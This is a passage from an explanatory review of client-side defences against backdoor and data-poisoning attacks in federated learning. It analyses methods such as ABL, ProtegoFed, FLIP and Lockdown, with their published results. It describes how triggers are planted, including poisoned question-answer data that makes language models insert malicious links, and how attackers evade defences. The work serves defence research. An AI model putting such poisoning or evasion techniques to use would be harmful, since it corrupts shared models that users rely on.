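Hu and colleagues suggest that ABL may have failed because the server isolated suspicious examples before the attacker used any poison. That would explain why ABL did not help at all against the two attacks that started late. It explains the other attacks less well, since they started before epoch 20, when ABL normally isolates examples. On CINIC-10, a larger dataset of similar pictures, Mask started at epoch 8 and still succeeded 99.8% of the time against ABL. Timing is therefore probably only part of the explanation, and the server's inability to change the clients' parts of the model may also matter.

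FILTER starts at epoch 85. The server then trains a second copy of its own part of the model, at first only on examples with a high loss, and looks for examples on which the two copies disagree. FILTER needs the labels and the loss for each example, and the server has neither in ordinary federated learning.

Waiting can also make the attack less effective, as Hu and colleagues found when poisoning began at epoch 90. In ordinary federated learning, though, a later attack may last longer. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a word-prediction model at different points in 10,000 rounds of training. Backdoors from the very early rounds quickly disappeared, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. They attribute this to honest clients' early updates, which are large and overwrite the backdoor, whereas later ones mostly cancel out. ABL looks for poisoned data early in training,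 when a malicious client may have the least to gain from attacking.

### Nine clients comply and one doesn't

An invented example shows why it isn't enough for most clients to run ABL. Suppose that ten clients have equal weight and take part in every round. Let b measure how strongly the shared model connects the trigger with the target class, starting at 0. Nine clients run ABL on clean data. The tenth sends updates that push b up by 1 unit per round, which averaging reduces to 0.1. Meanwhile, the model forgets 5% of the existing backdoor in each round as it trains on clean data. The strength of the backdoor then follows

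b(next) = 0.95 · b + 0.1

| Round | Strength of the backdoor (b) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1.28 |
| 50 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 1.99 |

The backdoor stops growing when the model loses as much of it in a round as the tenth client adds. At that point 0.05 · b = 0.1, so b = 2. Whether 2 units are enough for the trigger to work depends on the model.

ABL doesn't appear in the formula because the nine honest clients have no poisoned examples to unlearn, so b would also settle at 2 if they trained normally. They could try a different defence against the tenth client's backdoor, but ABL works only on a client's own data. If the tenth client stopped reinforcing the backdoor, b would shrink by 5% per round, halving about every 14 rounds. The outcome therefore depends on the tenth client, which has no interest in complying.

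More honest clients dilute the malicious client's updates and so weaken the backdoor. With 99 honest clients and one malicious client, b would settle at 0.2, but the malicious client could compensate by making its updates ten times as strong. A constant forgetting rate is also a simplification, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that some backdoors last much longer than others.

Running ABL may even reduce accuracy for the nine clients that comply, because it unlearns some good examples when the data is clean. Li and colleagues measured only a small loss, but *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports that ABL lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 data from 91.19% to 70.35%.

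### When every client is honest

The server doesn't need to enforce the defence if all the clients are honest and only their data is suspect, as when the attacker is a malicious data supplier. A hospital or bank in this position wants to get rid of the poison, so it has a reason to run ABL as the server sent it.

Such a client is much like the defender Li and colleagues had in mind, because it can see the loss on each of its examples and controls the training on its own machines.

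## Can honest clients find poisoned examples in their own data?

An honest client could therefore run ABL much as Li and colleagues designed it. But the client holds only a small part of the federation's data and trains for only a few epochs per round. No published experiment appears to test ABL run separately by the clients of an ordinary federation, so we can only infer what difficulties they would face.

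### ABL on 200 pictures

Suppose a client holds 200 pictures, and a malicious data supplier has poisoned 10 of them (5%). At the usual isolation rate of 1%, ABL isolates two pictures.

Two pictures could in principle be enough to unlearn the trigger. In the unlearning formula, each isolated picture has a weight of 1/2, while the eight other poisoned pictures have a combined weight of 8/198, or about 0.04. If both isolated pictures are poisoned, their combined weight of 1 towards unlearning the trigger is about 25 times the weight towards keeping it.

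A sample of two can easily go wrong. Suppose each isolated picture has a 90% chance of being poisoned, independently of the other. Out of 500 isolated pictures in a central dataset, about 450 would be poisoned almost every time. On the small client, there is an 81% chance that both pictures are poisoned, an 18% chance that only one is, and a 1% chance that neither is. If neither is, the client unlearns two clean pictures and keeps training on all ten poisoned ones. Averaging over many clients would smooth out such errors, provided the clients unlearn in the same rounds and take few steps in between.

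A small client also takes very few training steps. With batches of 64, one epoch is 782 steps on all of CIFAR-10 but only 4 steps on 200 pictures. Li and colleagues saw the loss on most kinds of poison drop to almost zero within two epochs of centralized training, or about 1,560 steps. A client with 200 pictures would need about 390 epochs to take that many steps alone. The gap in loss between poisoned and clean pictures can therefore develop only over many rounds, through the shared model.

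### Clients with no poison at all

ABL always isolates 1% of the data, so when only a few clients have poisoned data, most of the examples it isolates are clean. Suppose there are 100 clients with 200 pictures each, and ten of them hold ten poisoned pictures each. Every client isolates two pictures, so at least 180 of the 200 isolated pictures are clean.

| | ABL on the pooled data | ABL on each client |
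|---|---|---|
| Pictures isolated | 200 | 200 |
| Poisoned pictures among them, at best | 100 | 20 |
| Clean pictures unlearned, at best | 100 | 180 |

The 90 clients without poisoned examples unlearn the clean pictures that the model fits best. The ten affected clients could still weaken the backdoor, but the model becomes less accurate for the whole federation.

The drop in accuracy is hard to predict. In centralized training on clean datasets, it ranges from less than one percentage point to almost 25. A client that repeats gradient ascent on the same two pictures for several local epochs may do more harm. *Vertical Federated Unlearning via Backdoor Certification* (2024) warns that unlimited ascent can make a model's output practically random, and gives the client a bounded objective instead.

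### When the shared model already knows the trigger

In the first round, the client starts from an untrained model. From the second round on, it starts from a shared model that may already contain the backdoor, because other clients have poisoned data too. The table uses invented losses to show what the client might see at three points in training.

| What the shared model has learned | Loss on patched trucks labelled "bird" | Loss on typical clean pictures |
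|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| The backdoor, but not the clean task | 0.01 | 1.50 |
| Both | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the middle row, the client has an easier job than a central defender because it can rank its pictures by loss before it starts training, and the poisoned ones stand out. In the last row, the ranking is nearly useless, since many clean pictures will have a loss as low as the poisoned ones. The case in the middle row may never occur, since Wang and colleagues found that a model can learn the main task first when few clients are malicious.

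ABL's isolation loss is meant to prolong the middle phase by keeping the loss on clean pictures from falling too far. In a federation, every client would have to use it from the first round and switch to unlearning at the same time. Hospitals that take part in every round could agree on such a schedule. But a phone that takes part only once, after the switch, has no list of isolated pictures and can't easily make one with the model it receives.

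### Clients with few classes

ABL treats fast learning as a sign of poisoning, but a model also learns clean data quickly if nearly all of it has the same label. If a model ignores the picture and gives each class a probability equal to its share of the client's data, its loss on the client's largest class depends only on that class's share.

| Share of the largest class | Loss on its pictures |
|---|---|
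| 10% | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.05 |

ABL's loss threshold is 0.5, so once one class makes up more than about 61% of the data, the loss on its clean images can fall below the threshold before the model has learned any visual features.

If that class is "bird", the patched trucks are hard to tell from the real birds. Both are labeled "bird", so the model can reach a low loss on both by predicting "bird" every time. Using the patch would lower the loss only a little further, so the model is less likely to learn it quickly. ABL would probably isolate some ordinary birds on this client and make the model worse at recognizing the class for which the client has the most data.

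### Filters built for wrong labels

Existing client-side filters for honest labelling mistakes usually follow the opposite rule. *Federated Learning with Extremely Noisy Clients via Negative Distillation* (2023) describes the common trick of treating low-loss examples as clean. *FedNoiL* (2022) does something similar in federated learning. It measures the latest shared model's confidence in each of a client's labels, uses this to estimate how much of the client's data is mislabelled, and trains locally on the examples whose labels are probably correct.

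A patched truck labelled "bird" looks like a labelling mistake until the shared model learns the trigger. The model is then highly confident in the label, and this kind of filter would keep the picture as clean. The filter would therefore have to catch the poison in the early rounds, when its selections are least reliable. *FedNoiL* notes that the shared model is underconfident at that stage, so the method sharpens the model's predictions to compensate. *FedGSCA* (2025) also says that selecting data on clients depends on a good initial model, because mistakes otherwise build up.

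A hospital worried about both mistakes and poisoning would have to distrust the examples with the highest loss as well as those with the lowest.

### A central filter on ten clients

The best evidence on local filtering comes from GraCeFul, which filters the training data of language models without using the loss. It was designed for a central dataset. It computes the gradient of each example separately, converts it into frequencies, and groups the examples. The idea is that poisoned examples all train the model to do the same thing, so their gradients should resemble one another.

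Zhao and colleagues divided WebQA, a set of factual questions and answers, evenly among ten clients and poisoned 10% of each client's examples. The trigger was either a rare token such as "cf" (the text version of BadNets) or a whole sentence, and the attacker wanted the model to add an invitation to click a malicious link. Each client then ran GraCeFul on its own data.

The table shows how many of the poisoned examples the clients found. The third column gives the poisoning rate in the data they kept, calculated from the published recall (the share of poisoned examples found) and F1 score (which combines recall with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned). The calculation assumes that both scores cover all ten clients together.

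| Model and trigger | Poison found | Poisoning rate after filtering | Attack success without a defence | Attack success with GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rare token | 48.82% | 8.0% | 99.80% | 86.27% |
| Llama, sentence | 47.36% | 7.9% | 98.92% | 91.68% |
| Vicuna, rare token | 65.88% | 4.2% | 95.92% | 40.45% |
| Vicuna, sentence | 79.12% | 2.4% | 91.24% | 22.00% |

With Llama, the clients found almost half of the poisoned examples but threw away so many clean ones with them that the poisoning rate hardly changed. Only about 14% of the examples they flagged were poisoned, compared with 10% if they had chosen at random. With Vicuna, the filter was much more accurate, and the attack success rate fell along with the poisoning rate.

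Zhao and colleagues blame how little data each client has. In plots for two of the Vicuna clients, the filter missed all the poison on one and flagged many clean examples on the other. Results were mixed in a further test with 25 clients. On FreebaseQA, another set of questions, each client had only 200 examples, yet GraCeFul found all the poison in four different attacks and reduced their success rates to zero. On CoQA, which asks questions about a passage of text, it found 83.8% of the poison in an attack triggered by Bible-style wording, but the attack still succeeded 93.78% of the time. So a local filter can work on a small dataset, but a client can't know whether it will work on its own data.

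CUBE, another central filter, found none of the poison on most of these datasets. It has to train an auxiliary model on the local data first, and Zhao and colleagues think the clients had too little data for this.

### How ProtegoFed lets clients compare notes

ProtegoFed, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, keeps the sorting on the clients but gives each of them a common reference point. It runs once, before the first round of training:

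1. **Gradients.** Each client takes the initial shared model and computes a separate gradient for each of its examples. To save effort, it looks at only one of the small LoRA matrices, in the last layer of the model. In a model with seven billion weights, this matrix has 16,384 numbers.
2. **Frequencies.** The client applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the gradient as a mixture of slow and fast waves.
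3. **Local groups.** The client reduces each list of 16,384 numbers to two coordinates that keep similar examples close together. It then groups the examples with two different algorithms and uses the result with the clearer separation. If neither separation is clear enough, it treats all its data as clean.
4. **Centroids.** The client averages the full lists of the examples in its largest group and sends this average, called a centroid, to the server.
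5. **Groups of clients.** The server groups the centroids in the same way, averages those in the largest group, and sends the resulting global centroid to all clients.
6. **Removal.** Each client adds the global centroid to its data as if it were one more example and sorts everything again. It keeps the group that contains the global centroid and discards the rest.

The global centroid matters most when most of a client's data is poisoned. Suppose 120 of a client's 200 examples are poisoned. On its own, the client would mistake the larger group for the clean one and discard the 80 good examples. But the client's centroid is far from those of most other clients, so the server leaves it out of the average. The global centroid that the server sends back falls among the 80 good examples, so the client discards the other 120.

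The third step also avoids one of ABL's problems, because a client with clean data doesn't have to discard anything.

The second step, the transform, may be unnecessary because it doesn't change the distances between gradients. For two numbers a and b, it gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The gradients (3, 1) and (1, 1) become about (2.83, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), and the distance between them is 2 both before and after the transform. The same holds for 16,384 numbers, since the transform only rotates the data. Unless the code drops some of the frequencies, the groups should come out the same without this step, so converting the gradients to frequencies wouldn't help separate the poison.

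Zhao and colleagues also tried the other LoRA matrix in the same layer, but it found only 36.92% of the poisoned examples. They attribute this to the matrix's random starting values. A simpler explanation is that the two matrices are multiplied together and the first one starts at zero, so every gradient of the second is exactly zero before training. Sorting examples by identical gradients amounts to guessing, and the F1 score in this test is about what guessing would give.

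### Results on four sets of questions

The main test used four question-answering datasets, four attacks and 25 clients, each with 10% of its data poisoned. ProtegoFed found all the poisoned examples in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and attack, 99.4% in another and 92% in the last. The attack success rate was zero in all 16. Finding 92% was enough because it left less than 1% of the data poisoned, and in these experiments the backdoor began to appear at about 2%.

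It also worked with nine language models of between 1 and 70 billion weights, where it found at least 94.8% of the poison.

Zhao and colleagues then spread the poison unevenly, so that some clients had hardly any and others had mostly poisoned data. In the hardest of these settings, clients found about half of the poison without the global centroid and nearly all of it with the centroid. In another test, 60% of the clients had data that was 70% poisoned. Clients found 11% of the poison working alone and 98.8% with the global centroid.

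The last result depends on how the attackers were divided. The 60% consisted of two equal groups with different triggers and target outputs, so the clients with mostly clean data, at 40%, were still the largest group, and the server chose their centroids. If all the poison had come from one supplier with one trigger, the server would probably have chosen the poisoned centroids, causing honest clients to discard their good data. Zhao and colleagues confirm that the defence fails when poison dominates on all clients.

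In the uneven settings, the clients had different amounts of poisoned data, but all of them answered the same kind of question. The experiments don't test clients with different subjects, such as a bank and a hospital training a model together. Their clean examples might have quite different gradients, and the client with the rarer subject could lose good data.

All the attacks in the main test also taught the model to produce one fixed sentence, which probably makes the gradients of the poisoned examples unusually similar. When Zhao and colleagues used four different target sentences for the same trigger, ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poison. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence, so they conclude that an attacker can't easily evade the method and keep a working backdoor. But they count an attack as successful only if the output matches the attacker's text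 exactly, which would miss a backdoor that makes the model insult the user in different words each time.

### What does it cost?

ProtegoFed added about 13 seconds of computation, around 1% of the time for 100 rounds of training. Total training time was still slightly shorter than without the defence, because the clients had less data left to train on.

When none of the data was poisoned, the defence lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on each of the four datasets. It discarded more clean data when poison was present. When the poison was spread unevenly, the published scores for NQ, a set of questions with longer texts, imply that over 40% of the discarded examples were clean.

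A client that joins later can use the existing global centroid to filter its data. But the filter runs only once for each client, so it won't catch poisoned examples that the client collects afterwards. Repeating it would add little overhead, but gradients are comparable only if all clients compute them on the same version of the model.

### What a centroid reveals

Each client sends the server centroids, which it doesn't send in ordinary federated averaging. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can expose the examples behind them, and chose centroids partly because an average doesn't correspond to any real example. They don't test whether someone could recover data from a centroid.

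Anyone can reverse the cosine transform, so a centroid is in effect the gradient for one small matrix, averaged over the examples in a client's largest group. If the server already sees each client's update, the centroid probably adds little information, because the update covers all the trained matrices. An average over 180 examples should be hard to separate into individual gradients. An average over five would be less safe, and a client with very little data might send one.

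Sharing centroids is a bigger privacy problem in a federation that uses secure aggregation. The server has to group the clients' centroids, so it needs each one and not just their sum. ProtegoFed would therefore give the server information about each client that secure aggregation is supposed to hide, including a hint that a particular organisation's data is mostly poisoned.

### Poisoned data and malicious clients together

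ProtegoFed assumes that all clients are honest, but Zhao and colleagues also tested it with up to 40% of clients malicious. These clients sent the server the average of their poisoned examples as a false centroid, skipped the filtering and trained on poisoned data. The honest clients still found at least 99.49% of the poisoned examples in their own data, because the false centroids remained a minority.

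Filtering honest clients' data does nothing about the malicious clients' updates, so Zhao and colleagues added FreqFed, which groups the updates on the server and uses only those in the main group. With both defences, the attack success rate was zero even when 40% of clients were malicious.

FreqFed alone had failed in most of the earlier tests, where every client held some poisoned examples. On WebQA, the rare-token attack succeeded 98.23% of the time even with FreqFed in use. This makes sense because an update can't stand out for containing a backdoor if all the others contain it too. Once the honest clients have cleaned their data, the malicious updates do stand out. However, the malicious clients in this test didn't try to disguise their updates.

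### SCRUB-FL: sending a generator of suspicious pictures

*SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) also has clients look for poison in their own data, but the server uses what they find to make the finished model unlearn the backdoor. In each round, a client examines how the model represents the pictures in each class. It flags pictures that lie unusually far along the main direction of variation, and also splits each class into two groups and flags the smaller one. It then trains a small generative network to produce pictures like the flagged ones, and sends the network's weights to the server with its update.

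The server averages these generators. After training, the server generates 1,000 suspicious pictures and trains the model to give every class the same probability for them. At the same time, it trains the model on 500 clean pictures with their correct labels. Like the softened labels in the cumulative entropy method, equal probabilities give training a fixed target, which ABL's gradient ascent lacks.

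The test federation had 100 clients with unevenly distributed data. Between 20% and 40% of the clients were attackers who had poisoned 30% of their pictures but otherwise followed the rules, including when they trained the generator. In practice, they behaved like honest clients with poisoned data.

| Dataset | Attack success without a defence | With SCRUB-FL | Accuracy without a defence | With SCRUB-FL |
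|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.39% | 4.04% | 81.67% | 77.88% |
| GTSRB | 99.08% | 3.88% | 96.18% | 91.23% |

These figures are averages over three attacks that all use small patches as triggers. It isn't clear how much the generated pictures contribute to the result. Every client flags the smaller group in each class, even if all its data is clean, so the averaged generator must learn from many ordinary pictures. Wehbi and colleagues compare different ways of flagging pictures, but they don't report what happens if the server continues training on only the 500 clean pictures, which might weaken the backdoor by itself. Those pictures also come from the test set, and a real server would need another source.

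The generators may be a greater privacy risk than ProtegoFed's centroids. Wehbi and colleagues argue that a generator captures only the general character of the flagged pictures. But a client with 200 pictures might flag a few dozen, and a generator trained on so few for 20 epochs in every round could learn to reproduce some of them. Wehbi and colleagues don't test for this.

*FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, proposes filtering the data before training. The client groups its pictures by their main visual features, discards the most suspicious ones and blurs the moderately suspicious ones to try to spoil the trigger. The filter runs in a protected part of the client's hardware so that the client can't alter it. SCRUB-FL has no such protection, so a malicious client that controls its own software could send the server a generator of ordinary pictures.

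## Can honest clients counter a backdoor planted by another client?

An honest client with clean data has no pictures with the trigger to filter out, because the backdoor reaches it through the shared model. But it has correctly labelled pictures, which the server lacks, and it can train the shared model on them in any way it likes.

In several defences, honest clients change their local training so that their updates weaken any backdoor the model may contain, and averaging passes the correction on to everyone. In the earlier example with one malicious client among ten, the strength of the backdoor settled at 2 because the model lost only 5% of it per round. If the honest clients could raise that to 40%, the strength would settle at 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

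### FLIP: searching the model for a trigger

Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, have each honest client reconstruct a likely trigger from the shared model. For example, the client takes its clean truck pictures and looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model classify them as birds. It describes the pattern with a colour and a mask value for each pixel:

altered picture = (1 − mask) · picture + mask · pattern

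A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel as it is, and 1 replaces it completely. The client keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the mask and the pattern until they minimise

loss for the label "bird" + α · (sum of the mask values)

The first term makes the pattern work, and the second, weighted by a constant α, keeps it small. If the model contains the corner-patch backdoor, the pattern that minimizes their sum should resemble the corner patch.

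In a step called hardening, the client then stamps the reconstructed trigger on clean pictures, keeps their correct labels, and trains on them together with the originals. A truck with the patch is still labeled "truck", so ordinary gradient descent teaches the model to ignore the patch. Unlike ABL's gradient ascent, hardening gives the model a correct answer to learn, so the trigger's effect is less likely to move to another class.

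With ten classes, a client could search for 90 triggers, one for each pair of a source and a target class. To save time, a client taking part for the first time searches for one trigger per target class, which should work on pictures of all the other classes. It uses the changes in loss during these searches to estimate how large a trigger each pair would need. It stores these estimates and chooses the pairs for hardening based on them.

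FLIP selects class pairs that need a large trigger. This seems odd, since a planted backdoor should make a small trigger sufficient. Zhang and colleagues consider these pairs the most promising for hardening, so FLIP is apparently meant to make the model more resistant in general, without first identifying the class the attacker chose.

FLIP also allows for clients that lack some classes. If a client has more than five pictures of each class in a pair, it searches for triggers in both directions. Otherwise it searches only from the class it has. For example, a client with trucks but no birds can still look for a trigger that turns trucks into birds.

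In the last step of FLIP, after training, whoever uses the model rejects any prediction whose probability is below a threshold, such as 0.4 for CIFAR-10. Hardening should lower the model's confidence on images with the trigger, so this step should reject many of them.

### What FLIP's theorem proves

Zhang and colleagues call FLIP a provable defence, but their proof covers only a single-layer linear model trained by two clients, one honest and one malicious. In the proof, the honest client takes one training step. The malicious client sends the same update whether or not the honest client uses the defence, so its update cancels out when they compare the two outcomes.

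The first theorem limits how much the defence can change the loss on an example. A linear model calculates a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. If the defence changes the score of class t by dₜ, and the example's label is y, then

(smallest dₜ) − d_y ≤ change in loss ≤ (largest dₜ) − d_y

The table applies this to an invented picture of a patched truck, which the attacker wants the model to classify as a bird.

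| Class | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.98 | −2 | 0.78 |
| Truck | 0.01 | +1 | 0.16 |
| Cat | 0.01 | 0 | 0.06 |

The smallest change is −2 and the largest is +1, so the loss for "bird" must rise by between 0 and 3. It rises by 0.23, but the model still classifies the truck as a bird, so a higher loss doesn't necessarily mean that the attack fails.

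By the second theorem, if the reconstructed trigger is close enough to the real one at every pixel, the lower limit on the total change in loss across all test pictures with the trigger is at least zero. Zhang and colleagues take this as a guarantee that the attack success rate will fall. But the lower limit can never be above zero, because the smallest change in any score can't be larger than the change in the score for "bird". The theorem's condition therefore ensures only that hardening doesn't make the backdoor stronger, and doesn't show how much weaker the backdoor becomes.

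A client can't check the condition either, because it doesn't know the real trigger. The theorem also sets an upper limit on how much the loss on clean pictures can rise, but doesn't show that this limit is small.

The experiments are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues first reproduced the proof's setting with MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When the malicious client attacked in every round, FLIP cut the attack success rate from 63.78% to 4.90%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.03% to 80.76%.

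### How much of the protection comes from the clients?

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used ordinary image classifiers and 100 clients with heterogeneous data. Ten clients took part in each round, four of them malicious. The attacks began after the shared model had finished learning its normal task.

When each attacker took part only once, FLIP cut the attack success rate from 80.46% to 7.83% on CIFAR-10, and to 3.16% or less on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes. Attackers who took part in every round were harder to stop. The table shows their success rates with the whole defence and with each half alone.

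| Dataset | No defence | Rejection only | Hardening only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 51.75% | 22.35% | 1.93% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.99% | 98.53% | 30.67% | 17.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.73% | 83.13% | 52.47% | 22.90% |

On CIFAR-10, the honest clients' training alone left a backdoor that worked more than half the time. Rejection did almost nothing without this hardening, but the two together were much more effective than either alone. Rejecting a picture keeps the model from giving the attacker's chosen answer, but it also leaves the user without an answer, so a car that rejects a stop sign with a sticker on it needs another way to decide what to do.

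Rejection also caused most of the loss in accuracy on the two harder datasets. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 77.83% without a defence, 75.31% with hardening, and 71.28% with both hardening and rejection. The corresponding figures on Fashion-MNIST were 80.35%, 78.76% and 72.99%.

Zhang and colleagues write that all the existing defences they tested failed against the repeated attack. But in their results on MNIST, Krum, a rule the server uses to choose among updates, cut the attack success rate to 0.14% with slightly higher clean accuracy than FLIP. On CIFAR-10, however, Krum lowered clean accuracy to 40.29%.

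In an easy test on MNIST, with attackers who took part only once, FLIP kept the attack success rate below 2% whether the clients' data was very uneven or fairly similar, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

### When the reconstructed trigger is wrong

Hardening works only if the reconstructed trigger is similar to the real one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by giving the honest clients different patterns to train on.

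| Pattern on the honest clients' pictures | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 80.46% | 77.52% |
| Random white shapes | 81.72% | 77.89% |
| Random coloured shapes | 80.99% | 78.65% |
| Trigger reconstructed by FLIP | 7.83% | 73.41% |
| The real trigger | 2.64% | 76.98% |

Training on the wrong pattern gave no protection. The honest clients wouldn't notice, because accuracy stayed the same and they had no pictures with the real trigger to test the model on. Training on the real trigger lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point, so most of FLIP's loss in accuracy here seems to come from reconstructing the trigger imperfectly.

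Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed patches, which suit a search for a small pattern. They left triggers that change from picture to picture for future work. A faint pattern over the whole picture, such as the one used in the Blend attack that ABL struggled with, might also be hard to find because the search penalises large masks.

Zhang and colleagues tested attackers who knew about FLIP, ran its trigger search themselves, and added the triggers they found to their own poisoned pictures. The attack success rate stayed below 19% on all three datasets, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 60.08%. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failed attack, though the drop in accuracy might satisfy an attacker who only wanted to damage the model.

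### Patching the model after the last round

*Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Molina-Coronado, 2024) has honest clients search for triggers in every round but keep them to themselves. After the last round, they fine-tune the shared model on clean pictures and on pictures with the reconstructed triggers, all with correct labels. An attacker can't study the patched model and adjust a later update, because training has ended.

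The paper doesn't make clear whether the clients average their patched models again. If each client keeps its own, no malicious update can undo the patch, but the clients' models are no longer identical.

The tests used a small network, the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST datasets, and federations in which 40% of clients were malicious. The table gives the results for heterogeneous data. In the replacement attack, malicious clients enlarge their updates, as client A did in the earlier three-client example. In the distributed attack, each malicious client uses a different part of the trigger. The Neurotoxin attack plants the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change much.

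| Dataset and attack | Attack success without a defence | With patching | Clean accuracy without a defence | With patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, replacement | 99.1% | 6.4% | 97.8% | 95.4% |
| MNIST, distributed | 99.2% | 4.2% | 97.8% | 96.4% |
| MNIST, Neurotoxin | 83.6% | 0% | 97.6% | 95.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST, replacement | 98.4% | 0.4% | 86.9% | 86.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST, distributed | 98.8% | 0.2% | 85.8% | 84.6% |
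| Fashion-MNIST, Neurotoxin | 56.4% | 0.4% | 85.7% | 83.3% |

The paper's conclusion gives an attack success rate below 3%, but its results include rates as high as 6.4%. Even so, when clients had different data, patching was much more reliable than the five server-side defences it was compared with. One of them, LFighter, stopped every attack when the data was evenly distributed, but let the replacement and distributed attacks succeed at least 98% of the time when it wasn't. Even when differences between honest clients hide a malicious update from the server, a client can still search the model for a trigger.

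Molina-Coronado doesn't compare patching with the closely related FLIP, or test what happens if the clients reconstruct the wrong trigger. Like FLIP, patching trains the model to ignore specific patterns, so it presumably has the same weakness. The evidence from images of digits and clothes is also limited, since FLIP did much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

### Lockdown: limiting which weights each client can change

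*Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) lets each client train only a quarter of the model's weights, and at the end removes the weights that few clients have chosen. It doesn't reconstruct the trigger.

They developed the method after trying to prune a backdoor from a finished federated model by setting suspicious weights to zero. Cutting the attack success rate to about 30% required removing so many weights that clean accuracy fell by about 35 percentage points. The weights responsible for the backdoor looked much like the rest, whereas they had stood out more in a model trained centrally on poisoned data.

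Each client has a mask that marks the weights it may train. All the masks are the same at first, then change in every round:

1. The client computes the gradient on its own data and adds some weights with large gradients to its mask. It skips this step in the first round.
2. It trains only the weights in its mask.
3. It drops the same number of weights from the mask, choosing those closest to zero.
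4. It sends its update and its new mask to the server, which averages the updates.

After the last round, the server counts how many masks include each weight. With 40 clients, it keeps a weight if at least 20 masks include it, and otherwise sets it to zero. The table shows three invented weights (real ones rarely have such clear roles).

| What the weight helps to recognise | Honest clients using it | Malicious clients using it | Decision |
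|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 30 | 2 | Keep |
| The corner patch | 3 | 4 | Set to zero |
| A kind of truck that few clients have | 12 | 1 | Set to zero |

As the last row shows, heterogeneous data lowers accuracy because a weight that is useful to only a minority of honest clients may not get enough votes.

Huang and colleagues tested Lockdown on CIFAR-10 with 40 clients, four of which were malicious and had poisoned half their data. With heterogeneous data, Lockdown cut the attack success rate from 86.4% to 3.4%, but it also lowered clean accuracy from 88.8% to 86.1%. In tests with different data distributions, it lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points when clients had similar data and by 3.7 points when their data differed most. On other datasets, the attack success rate was 5% or lower except on heterogeneous Fashion-MNIST data, where it was 15.6%.

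They also measured how often the model correctly classified images containing the trigger, a measurement not included in the main ABL results. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, this share rose from 13.0% to 82.2%, so the trigger had mostly lost its effect rather than shifting images to another wrong class.

However, malicious clients can refuse to update their masks. When they kept the initial mask, the attack succeeded 63.5% of the time with evenly distributed data and 86.3% with heterogeneous data, as often as without a defence. The defence probably fails because the honest clients' masks hardly change either. By default, each client replaces at most one in 10,000 weights per round, so most weights in the initial mask still have enough votes after 200 rounds. Raising this initial rate to one in ten cut the success rates to 3.5% and 4.6% and lowered clean accuracy by just over one percentage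 point.

Attackers could get past Lockdown if they knew which weights its final selection would keep, because they could plant the backdoor in those weights. The attack succeeded 44.7% of the time with evenly distributed data and 86.3% of the time with heterogeneous data. Huang and colleagues consider it hard to carry out because it requires access to the final selection or to other clients' masks.

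### Separating features and resetting layers

*FLPurifier* (2024) splits the model into a feature extractor and a classifier, and trains them separately. This resembles DBD, the centralised defence that learns features before it uses labels. FLPurifier trains the extractor by contrastive learning, which generally gives related pictures similar features and unrelated pictures different ones. The defence is meant to break the link between the trigger's features and the target class before the server combines the models.

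The classifiers could still contain a backdoor, so FLPurifier weights them differently in the average and adjusts these weights during training. The paper reports effective protection on six datasets with "negligible performance degradation". Its abstract gives no figures and doesn't discuss heterogeneous data.

*Fed-CBE* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, relies on making the model forget. It is designed against attackers who build up a backdoor gradually over many rounds, and it combines three changes to local training. Clients periodically reset some of the model's deep layers, alternating between them, to disrupt the build-up. They also train the model to spread whatever probability it doesn't give the correct class evenly over the other classes. For example, if it gives a picture of a truck a probability of 0.91 for "truck", each of the nine other classes should get 0.01,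 so that "bird" has no advantage. Finally, clients train the model to imitate their own earlier local models, to recover the accuracy lost in the resets.

Because the client doesn't reconstruct a trigger, it can't train on the wrong one. But it can even out the probabilities only on clean pictures, so the effect has to carry over to pictures with the trigger. The earlier local models may also contain the backdoor, because the client trained them from the shared model. Li, Shen and colleagues report attack success rates near zero in most settings on three datasets, without a loss of accuracy on the main task. Neither their abstract nor FLPurifier's includes a specific claim about heterogeneous data, so the evidence for both methods is harder to judge than the evidence for FLIP or Lockdown.

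### How many clients must be honest?

FLIP's success depends on whether the honest clients' updates weaken the backdoor faster than the malicious ones strengthen it, so in principle it doesn't require an honest majority. In the main experiments, six of the ten clients in each round were honest, and all six ran the defence. In a real federation, some honest phones might be unable to run it because of old software or low battery, and their updates would then only dilute the backdoor.

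Like ProtegoFed, Lockdown needs an honest majority, and a narrow one may not be enough. If 16 of 40 clients are malicious and all include the same weight in their masks, the weight survives if only four honest clients include it too. When Huang and colleagues made 40% of clients malicious, Lockdown still lowered the attack success rate by at least 30 percentage points compared with no defence, but this was a much smaller reduction than with 10%.

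Client-side patching worked when 60% of clients were honest. Li, Shen and colleagues say that Fed-CBE also keeps attack success very low when the share of malicious clients is high.

### What the defences cost a phone

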